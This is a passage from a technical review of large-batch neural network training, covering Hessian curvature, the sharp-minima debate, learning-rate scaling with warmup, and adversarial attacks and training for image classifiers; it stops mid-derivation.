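# Large-batch training, loss curvature and adversarial vulnerability

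## Batch size, loss curvature and adversarial examples

Large-batch training computes each update of a neural network's weights from thousands of examples instead of a few dozen. Engineers use it because many processors can share the work of one update, which shortens training. Loss curvature describes how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly from their trained values. Adversarial vulnerability is a trained classifier's tendency to give a wrong answer after someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input, often too small for a person to notice.

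Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) connected the three subjects in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, which reported that image classifiers trained with large batches end at points of high curvature and are easier to fool. Batch size could affect either curvature or resistance to attack without affecting the other, and even if it affects both, curvature may not be the reason the classifiers are easier to fool. Evaluating these claims requires concepts from optimisation and from the study of adversarial attacks.

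### The SGD update, and steps against epochs

Researchers usually train image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant of it. For a training example x, the loss ℓ(x, w) measures how badly a network with weights w predicts the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At each step the algorithm takes B examples, the batch, averages their gradients, and moves the weights against that average. With B for the batch size and η for the learning rate, the update that Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write down is

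w ← w − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(x, w),

where the sum runs over the batch. In practice most people add momentum, which keeps a running total u of past gradients and moves along that:

u ← m · u + (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(x, w), then w ← w − η · u.

The factor m is often 0.9. If the gradient held steady at g, u would settle at g/(1 − m), or ten times g, so a learning rate η of 0.1 with momentum moves the weights about as far per step as a learning rate of 1 without it. Some software includes η in the running total. Goyal and colleagues point out that the two versions are equivalent while η is constant but differ when it changes.

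An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes N/B steps with N training examples and a batch size of B. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch and a batch size of 5,000 gives 10. Over 100 epochs, both runs compute five million per-example gradients, but the small-batch run takes 50,000 steps and the large-batch run takes 1,000.

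If the examples are drawn independently, the variance of the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/B, so a larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Raising B while keeping the number of epochs and the learning rate fixed therefore changes both the noise in each step and the number of steps.

### Curvature in the weights

L(w) is the average loss over the training set as a function of the weights w. Its gradient gives the slope in every direction. Its Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, which describes how the slope changes. Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only scales it, and the scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is the second derivative of the loss along that eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, corresponds to the direction in which the loss curves upward most sharply, and it is the usual measure of weight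 curvature.

For a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½λw², the curvature is λ and the minimum is at w = 0. Moving the weight 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if λ = 1 and by 0.5 if λ = 100. For an example that the network had classified correctly with near certainty, a rise of 0.005 in cross-entropy leaves the probability of the correct class above 0.99, while a rise of 0.5 cuts it to about 0.61. Curvature also limits the learning rate η. A step of plain gradient descent turns w into (1 − ηλ)w, which is closer to the minimum only if η is below 2/λ, a limit of 2 when λ = 1 and 0.02 when λ = 100.

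With many weights, the second-order expansion of the loss around a point is L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a move of length r along the top eigenvector of H raises the loss by about ½λ₁r², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Moves of the same length in other directions raise it less, sometimes hardly at all. The expansion is accurate for small moves but may be inaccurate for larger ones.

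The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute the product Hv for any vector v without storing the Hessian H, using about as much computation as one gradient. The method computes the gradient g, takes its dot product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. Since v is constant, the result is exactly Hv. An older method compared the gradients at weights w and w + rv for a small r, but it loses precision to rounding because it subtracts two nearly identical vectors.

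Power iteration turns these products into an eigenvalue:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Scale the result back to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until the estimate of the eigenvalue, vᵀHv, stops changing.

Power iteration works because any starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales every component by its own eigenvalue. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50 and their components start out equal. After ten rounds the first component is 1,024 times the second, and the vector points almost exactly along the top eigenvector. Removing the component along that eigenvector and repeating the procedure gives the next eigenvalue. Yao and colleagues computed the top 20 eigenvalues this way in 2018, iterating until the relative error of each fell to one part in ten thousand.

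Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, so on rare occasions it returns a negative one, as *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) notes. The top eigenvalue describes curvature in only one direction out of millions, so *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software package for these measurements, also computes the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. It estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. The eigenvalues also depend on which examples are used to compute L. In the 2018 study, the top 20 eigenvalues over the full CIFAR-10 training set were positive, but the Hessian for a single random image also had negative eigenvalues.

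### Curvature in the input

Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the input instead of the weights gives the input Hessian, ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, whose largest eigenvalue is the input curvature. The input Hessian has a row and column for every input value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), while the weight Hessian has one for every weight. There is a separate input Hessian for each image. Input curvature describes how the loss curves as the input changes with the weights fixed, rather than as the weights change with the data fixed.

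The loss can have low curvature in the weights and high curvature in the input, or the reverse. Yao and colleagues show this with least squares, and a one-weight model gives a numerical example. Let the model be θx, the target 1 and the loss (θx − 1)². The second derivative is 2x² with respect to θ and 2θ² with respect to x. With θ = 10 and x = 0.1, the fit is perfect, the weight curvature is 0.02 and the input curvature is 200. With θ = 0.1 and x = 10, the fit is still perfect but the two curvatures are swapped. Adding 0.1 to the input raises the loss by 1 in the first case and by 0.0001 in the second. So a small weight curvature guarantees nothing about the input curvature, and any link between the two in real networks has to be established with evidence from those networks.

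When a network's hidden units are ReLUs, which output either zero or their input unchanged, its scores are piecewise linear in the image, so all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss. Yao and colleagues used this to prove that the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input, and that its rank is at most the number of classes. An attacker can also use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training drives the average gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, but ordinary training does not directly limit the input gradient, and a large input gradient is enough to make the network vulnerable.

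### Adversarial examples and attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image z, within distance ε of x, that the classifier labels differently. The distance measure and the limit ε together make up the threat model. Most work uses the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The same limit may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031 in different papers, so ε values are comparable only on the same pixel scale.

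Many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear unit with n weights of average size a. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the output by εan. This change grows with n even though the limit on each input's change, ε, stays the same. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by nearly 1.

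The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the whole network as locally linear and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, w)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, w)) ).

Π clips every value back to within ε of the original image. Attackers commonly start PGD from a random point inside the allowed region, and may restart it several times and keep the worst result.

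Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated ε. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A one-step attack such as FGSM can therefore overstate a network's robustness. FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the original image, and if the loss bends within the allowed region, the best direction at that image may be a poor one at distance ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, report results that show the size of this overstatement at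 ε = 8/255 for one CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack.

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

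Attacks on the network itself are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope the examples also fool the target. The last two rows show how much the attack's success depends on the substitute. In a query attack, the attacker needs no substitute. They submit modified images to the target, read its output scores and keep the changes that help.

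White-box attacks should be the strongest, since an attacker who knows the weights could also use any transferred example. When a transfer or query attack does better, the white-box attack has failed for a technical reason, usually gradient masking, where the gradient near the image is zero or misleading although adversarial examples lie close by. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this pattern in networks trained against FGSM, which resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones.

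PGD can fail in this way too. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, PGD's gradients were zero at nearly every pixel. Dividing the output scores by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, was enough to make the attack work.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point found so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by a second gap between scores so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack,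 is a query attack that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The defence with the vanishing gradients had an accuracy of 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full suite. They recommended the suite as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models by 2022, next to the best-known accuracy for each.

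### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training minimises the loss on unperturbed examples, as in the SGD update above. Adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed ones. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of ℓ(x + δ, y, w) ].

Here y is the label and δ is the perturbation. The inner problem is an attack on the current network, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD on every image in the batch, then makes a normal SGD update with the altered images. Batch size and learning rate mean the same as in natural training, but with seven PGD steps, each weight update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

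The attack used in training matters as much as the one used in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε, networks trained only against FGSM overfit to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and have no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD produced much more robust networks but lowered clean accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network design they used could reach 95.2% with natural training, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network in the table.

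On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' naturally trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%, while their adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Almost any naturally trained network scores close to zero at an ε this large, so comparing such networks requires an ε small enough that they still classify some attacked images correctly.

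## The sharp-minima explanation of the large-batch accuracy gap, 2016–2017

Engineers noticed that networks trained with larger batches often classified test data less accurately, even when they fitted the training data just as well. The best-known explanation, published in 2016, is that large batches lead to sharp minima, and that networks at sharp minima do worse on new data than networks at flat ones. A sharp minimum is a low-loss point around which the loss rises quickly as the weights move. The idea that flat minima are better is almost twenty years older.

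### Flat minima and description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and the network's outputs hardly change. They measured its size with a box centred on the trained weights. Each edge of the box belongs to one weight, and half its length, Δwᵢ, is the distance that weight i can move, with the others moving inside their own limits, before the outputs change by more than a small tolerance. With a wide box, a person could describe the network without giving its weights precisely. Apart from a constant, the number of bits in the description is

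−Σ log₂ Δwᵢ.

In most of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments, weights lie between −30 and 30. Specifying a weight to within 0.01 takes about 12 bits, one for each time the interval is halved. Specifying it to within 1 takes about five.

The minimum description length principle holds that, among models that fit the data, those with shorter descriptions tend to predict new data better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a Bayesian argument, which assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions. They conceded that if every function were equally likely, no method could be expected to beat one that only reduces training error.

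Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's training method minimises the sum of the training error and the bit count. They tried it on a two-class problem with 200 noisy training points, where the noise makes 9.27% the lowest possible error rate. Ten networks trained this way came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten trained by ordinary gradient descent ended 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. These networks had only 20 hidden units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not expect ordinary training to find flat minima. They wrote that steepest descent leads away from flat regions, so running it from several starting points and keeping the flattest result would not work. The 2016 explanation, however, requires ordinary training to find flat minima when batches are small.

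### Six networks at two batch sizes

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks, each with a batch size of 256 and again with a batch size of 10% of the training set. Two were fully connected, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on speech recordings (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional, with a shallower design modelled on AlexNet and a deeper one modelled on VGG, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All six used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and variance, and were trained with ADAM, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers continued each run until the loss stopped improving and repeated each experiment from five random starting points.

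Computing Hessian eigenvalues seemed too expensive to them, so they searched a small box around the trained weights w for the highest training loss. Their sharpness score is

100 × [ max L(w + y) − L(w) ] / [ 1 + L(w) ], with each |yᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1).

With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 may move by about 0.001 and a weight of 2 by 0.003. The table gives averages over the five runs, with the sharpness scores for this ε.

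| Network and data | Large batch | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 6,000 | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | about 72,000 | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
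| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in all twelve cases. Test accuracy did not rise to a peak and then fall during training, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

A score of 925 means that the search found a point inside the box where the loss was at least 9.25 higher. By comparison, a network that gives each of ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. For the same design trained with a batch size of 256, the rise was about 0.09. The search ran for only ten iterations, so the true maxima may be higher. To check whether the high losses came from just a few unusual directions, Keskar and colleagues repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces, where the large-batch scores were still 12 to 84 times the small-batch ones. However,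 the loss around the large-batch minima rose steeply only in a subspace of roughly 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat in most other directions.

The sharpness difference is a poor predictor of the accuracy gap. On MNIST, the large-batch sharpness score was 167 times the small-batch score and the accuracy gap was 0.2 points. For the VGG-type network on CIFAR-100, the ratio was 33 and the gap was 5.3 points. This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets differ in difficulty and MNIST leaves little room for a gap.

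Keskar and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line through a small-batch solution w_S and a large-batch solution w_L:

L((1 − α)w_S + αw_L), for α from −1 to 2.

The plots show training and test loss and accuracy along a straight line through a small-batch solution, at α = 0, and a large-batch solution, at α = 1. For each network, the pair was picked at random from the five runs. The loss rose far more steeply around the large-batch solution, and a second set of plots along a curved path showed the same difference.

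### From gradient noise to lower accuracy

The explanation joins these measurements to several claims that Keskar and colleagues inferred:

1. Averaging over more examples makes the gradient less noisy. This follows from the statistics of sampling.
2. Noise drives the weights out of sharp minima and lets them settle in flat ones, so runs with little noise stay in sharp minima. This is inferred.
3. Large-batch runs end at sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues measured this with their score.
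4. Large-batch networks are less accurate on test data. They measured this too, on all six networks.
5. The loss on test data resembles the training loss with its minimum slightly shifted, and a shift costs more where the loss is sharp. This is inferred, and their only illustration of it is a hypothetical sketch.
6. The accuracy gap is therefore due to sharpness. This is inferred from the two measured differences occurring together.

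With the one-weight loss ½λw² from the previous section, the same shift between the training and test minima would raise the test loss 100 times as much at λ = 100 as at λ = 1. The experiments don't establish that the shift is the same size for both curvatures in real networks.

The best evidence for the role of noise is a warm-start experiment. Keskar and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs with a batch size of 256, then started a large-batch run from the weights saved after each epoch. Runs from early epochs ended as sharp and as inaccurate as ordinary large-batch runs. Those from later epochs ended flatter and more accurate, apparently because the small-batch phase had already found a flat region. Small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times farther from the starting weights than large-batch ones.

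These results fit the noise explanation but don't isolate noise, because on CIFAR-10 a batch size of 256 also gives the network about 20 times as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 5,000. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) later gave the noise explanation a mathematical form, in which the chance that SGD selects a flat minimum over a sharp one depends exponentially on sharpness, batch size and learning rate. The accuracy gap may therefore depend on how the learning rate is set at each batch size, and the 2016 results don't show whether the gap would remain if the learning rate were tuned separately for each. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed longer training as a remedy.

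One of Keskar and colleagues' experiments weakens the link between sharpness and accuracy, because augmenting the training data removed most of the accuracy gap while the minima remained sharp. When they trained the four convolutional networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, the large-batch versions came within 1.6 points of the small-batch ones on two networks and beat them on the other two. The large-batch sharpness scores fell by between a third and two thirds, but at 104 to 469 they were still far above the small-batch scores in the table. Adversarial training with large batches didn't change the accuracy or the sharpness much.

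Theory gives no general guarantee that flatness helps either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness helps depends on the architecture and the data. In some settings, flatness provably implies good performance on new data. In others, some of the flattest solutions perform badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to find good ones. In still others, such bad solutions exist, but the algorithms find good ones anyway, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

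### The rescaling objection

Sharpness may not be a property of the trained classifier. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that many different settings of the weights give the same classifier but can differ enormously in sharpness.

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights θ₁ by α and dividing the second layer's weights θ₂ by α therefore leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling does change the Hessian of the loss, dividing second derivatives with respect to two first-layer weights by α², multiplying those with respect to two second-layer weights by α², and leaving the mixed ones the same.

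The smallest case has one weight in each layer, so the output is θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x). For a single training example with x = 1, target 1 and loss ½(output − 1)², the loss is zero whenever θ₁ and θ₂ are positive and θ₁θ₂ = 1. At those points the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ₁ = θ₁² + θ₂².

| α | θ₁ | θ₂ | Output at x = 1 | λ₁ | Loss after adding 0.1 to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
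| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | about 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | about 10,000 | 50 |

All three networks return x for a positive input x and 0 for any other input. They have the same accuracy on any test set, the same input curvature and the same response to any adversarial perturbation. Their weight curvatures, however, differ by a factor of up to 5,000.

Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian can likewise be rescaled to make λ₁ arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Flattening a minimum by rescaling is harder. In the example, θ₁² + θ₂² cannot fall below 2 while θ₁θ₂ = 1, so there is a limit to how flat these minima can be made.

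Normalization removes even that limit. When a layer's output does not depend on the overall size of its weights, multiplying them by c leaves the function unchanged and divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights by c². Dinh and colleagues showed this for weight normalization, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. They expected batch normalization, which all six of the 2016 networks used, to behave similarly.

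Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's verbal definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected low-error region around a minimum. By that definition, every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is infinitely flat, because the region includes the minimum's rescaled copies. Rescaling can also inflate the full-space version of Keskar and colleagues' score. If it makes the first layer's weights small enough, the search box contains the point where they are all zero, and there the network ignores its input. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar way to inflate the random-subspace version for ordinary ReLU networks.

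They extended the warning to inputs, since the gradient with respect to an input depends on how the data is scaled or preprocessed. This is less of a problem for adversarial robustness, where the threat model fixes the pixel scale used to measure ε.

Dinh and colleagues proved that sharp minima with good test accuracy exist. Their argument does not establish whether training ever reaches such minima, or whether sharpness predicts accuracy among trained networks.

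### Two runs of the same network

Yao and colleagues replied in 2018 that reparametrization can change sharpness arbitrarily, but not when one compares runs of the same model that differ only in training settings. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) argues instead that no transformation can turn a minimum that is flat with respect to all weights into a sharp one. This is true, since rescaling a Hessian of zeros gives zeros, but the small-batch minima of 2016 had sharpness scores well above zero, so the argument does not apply to them.

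Yao and colleagues are right that nobody rescaled their networks by hand, but training settings can also change the size of the weights, and in a normalized layer this has the same effect on the Hessian. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) show how large the effect can be in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained a nine-layer VGG network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using batch sizes of 128 and 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions, as in the 2016 study. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network was more accurate on test data in both cases.

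The reversal comes from the size of the weights. A shift of fixed size is a bigger relative change to small weights, so whichever network had smaller weights looked sharper. Without weight decay, weights grow during training, and the small-batch network ended with larger ones because it made more updates, about 390 per epoch at a batch size of 128 compared with about six at 8,192. With weight decay, the small-batch network's weights shrank at each update and ended smaller.

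Li and colleagues then corrected for size. They drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled each filter's part of it (a filter being the group of weights that produces one output channel) to the length of the corresponding filter in the trained network:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖,

where θᵢⱼ is the j-th filter of layer i and dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction. Plots along these directions still showed sharper minima for the large batch, with or without weight decay, and the sharper minima had higher test error. The difference was much smaller than in the uncorrected plots, and Li and colleagues described it as not dramatic. They judged it by eye along random directions, which says little about the single sharpest direction that λ₁ measures.

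The 2018 reply does not remove the objection, because Yao and colleagues trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues had found smaller weights in the large-batch network under that condition, and smaller weights inflate curvature in any normalized layer. The same bias may have affected the 2016 scores. The search box used to compute them has a half-width of ε(|wᵢ| + 1), which stays close to ε when weights are small. Small-batch networks had moved much farther from their starting points, which suggests larger weights. If a normalized layer's weights were three times larger in one network, its second derivatives would be nine times smaller for that reason alone. The large-batch scores were between 9 and 223 times the small-batch ones, so weight size might account for much of the difference in some networks and little of it in others.

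A measure unaffected by rescaling would settle the matter, and researchers are still trying to build one. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes tr(G⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights. Rescaling changes G and H in matching ways that cancel out. The proof requires G to be invertible, but Dinh and colleagues had already noted that in a ReLU network it is not, because moving the weights along the rescaling direction does not change the predictions. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and they acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant.

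## Scaling the learning rate with the batch size, and warmup

Engineers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size to make up for having fewer updates per epoch. Comparing batch sizes at a fixed learning rate therefore mixes the effect of the larger batch with the effect of a learning rate that may be too low for it. How far the learning rate can rise depends on the curvature of the loss.

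### The linear scaling rule

The linear scaling rule multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by a factor of k. Alex Krizhevsky recommended it in 2014, and *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) gives a simple reason for it, that the number of steps falls by the same factor. Goyal and colleagues give a fuller argument by comparing k small steps with one large one.

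Suppose training starts at weights w₀ and takes k steps at learning rate η, each on a separate batch of B examples. The weights are then

wₖ = w₀ − (η/B) · Σⱼ Σₓ ∇ℓ(x, wⱼ),

where j runs from 0 to k − 1 and x runs over the examples in batch j. Now merge the k batches into one batch of kB examples and take a single step at learning rate η′:

w′ = w₀ − (η′/kB) · Σⱼ Σₓ ∇ℓ(x, w₀).

Both sums cover the same examples. The small steps use gradients at the current weights wⱼ, while the large step uses gradients at w₀. If the gradients barely change over the k steps, the sums are nearly equal, and the two results agree only if η′/kB = η/B, so η′ = kη. Goyal and colleagues call this condition on the gradients a strong assumption.

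The assumption is stronger when the curvature is higher. The table shows this for the one-weight loss ½λw², where each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. It compares 32 steps at learning rate η with one step at 32η, starting from w = 1.

| ηλ | Weight after 32 steps at η | Weight after one step at 32η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 0.05 | 0.194 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | −2.2 |

When ηλ = 0.001, the two agree. At 0.05 the large step overshoots the minimum, and at 0.1 it ends farther from the minimum than it started, so repeating it makes the weight grow without limit. The approximation needs kηλ to be well below 1, so it fails when k or the curvature λ is too large. Goyal and colleagues expected it to fail early in training, when the network changes quickly, and at very large batch sizes.

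### ImageNet in one hour

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. The dataset has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their baseline used a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, and took 29 hours on eight graphics processors. With a batch size of 8,192 and 256 processors, training took one hour. Every run lasted 90 epochs, which is about 450,000 updates for the baseline and 14,000 for the large batch. Apart from the learning rate, they kept the settings the same.

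The linear scaling rule gives a learning rate of 3.2 for a batch of 8,192. The researchers tried three schedules. The first started at 3.2. The second trained for five epochs at 0.1 and then jumped to 3.2 (constant warmup). The third raised the rate by an equal amount at each step from 0.1 to 3.2 over five epochs, or about 780 steps (gradual warmup). The table gives the error on 50,000 validation images, averaged over five runs.

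| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Constant | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | None | 41.67% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | Gradual | 24.79% |

With gradual warmup, the large-batch error was within 0.14 points of the baseline, and the training curves matched closely after about 20 epochs. Constant warmup was worse than no warmup, because the error spiked when the rate jumped to 3.2 and training never fully recovered. Leaving the rate at 0.1 was by far the worst choice. At a batch size of 8,192, halving the scaled rate of 3.2 raised the error by 0.5 points and doubling it raised the error by 0.3 points, so the scaling rule gave a rate close to the best one without a search.

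Validation error stayed almost flat from a batch size of 64 up to 8,192 and then rose. Beyond 65,536, training diverged. When validation error rose, training error rose too. Without warmup, the large-batch network had about 2.1 points more training error, enough to account for its 1.2 points of extra validation error. At batch sizes of 16,384 and above, the training curves stayed apart from the baseline for all 90 epochs. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches made ImageNet networks harder to train rather than worse at generalising. By contrast, the networks that showed the large-batch gap in 2016 fitted their training data almost perfectly and still did worse on test images.

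Two details of the set-up also helped. Batch normalization computes its means and variances from the images in a batch, so each image's loss depends on the others, and changing the batch size slightly changes the loss function. Goyal and colleagues avoided this by computing the statistics over the 32 images on each processor, whatever the total batch size. They also set one scaling factor in each block of the network to zero at the start, which reduced the error at a batch size of 8,192 from 24.11% to 23.74%.

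The rule works less well for other networks. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* reports that the older AlexNet lost about one point of accuracy at a batch size of about 1,000, and that batch sizes beyond 2,000 were difficult because training diverged at the larger learning rates. Linear scaling worked much better for networks with batch normalization.

### Gradient noise and the ratio η/B

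The linear rule also follows from the noise in the gradient. The gradient on a batch of B examples equals the gradient g over the whole training set plus a random error. If C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, the error has covariance C/B, as long as the batch is small compared with the training set. One update with learning rate η then moves the weights by −ηg plus a random displacement with covariance η²C/B.

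Now consider a stretch of training that is short enough for g and C to stay roughly constant, and in which the learning rates of the steps add up to some small total t. It contains t/η steps. The systematic movement over the stretch is −tg, whatever the learning rate. The covariances of independent errors add, so the random movement has covariance

(t/η) · η²C/B = t · (η/B) · C.

The learning rate η and batch size B enter only through the ratio η/B. An epoch over N examples has N/B steps, so its learning rates add up to ηN/B, which for fixed N also depends only on this ratio. Two runs with the same η/B should therefore behave alike when compared epoch by epoch. The linear scaling rule is to keep η/B constant.

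Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, expressed this as a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that drifts and jitters continuously:

dw = −g dt + √(η/B) · R dW,

where W is a continuous random walk and R is a matrix with RRᵀ = C. SGD approximates this equation in steps of size η. Every pair of η and B with the same ratio approximates the same equation, provided that the steps are small enough.

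They also derived a link to curvature. Near a minimum with zero loss, assume that the loss is quadratic and that the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian H. The noise then keeps the weights jittering around the minimum, and the average loss settles at

(η/4B) · tr(H),

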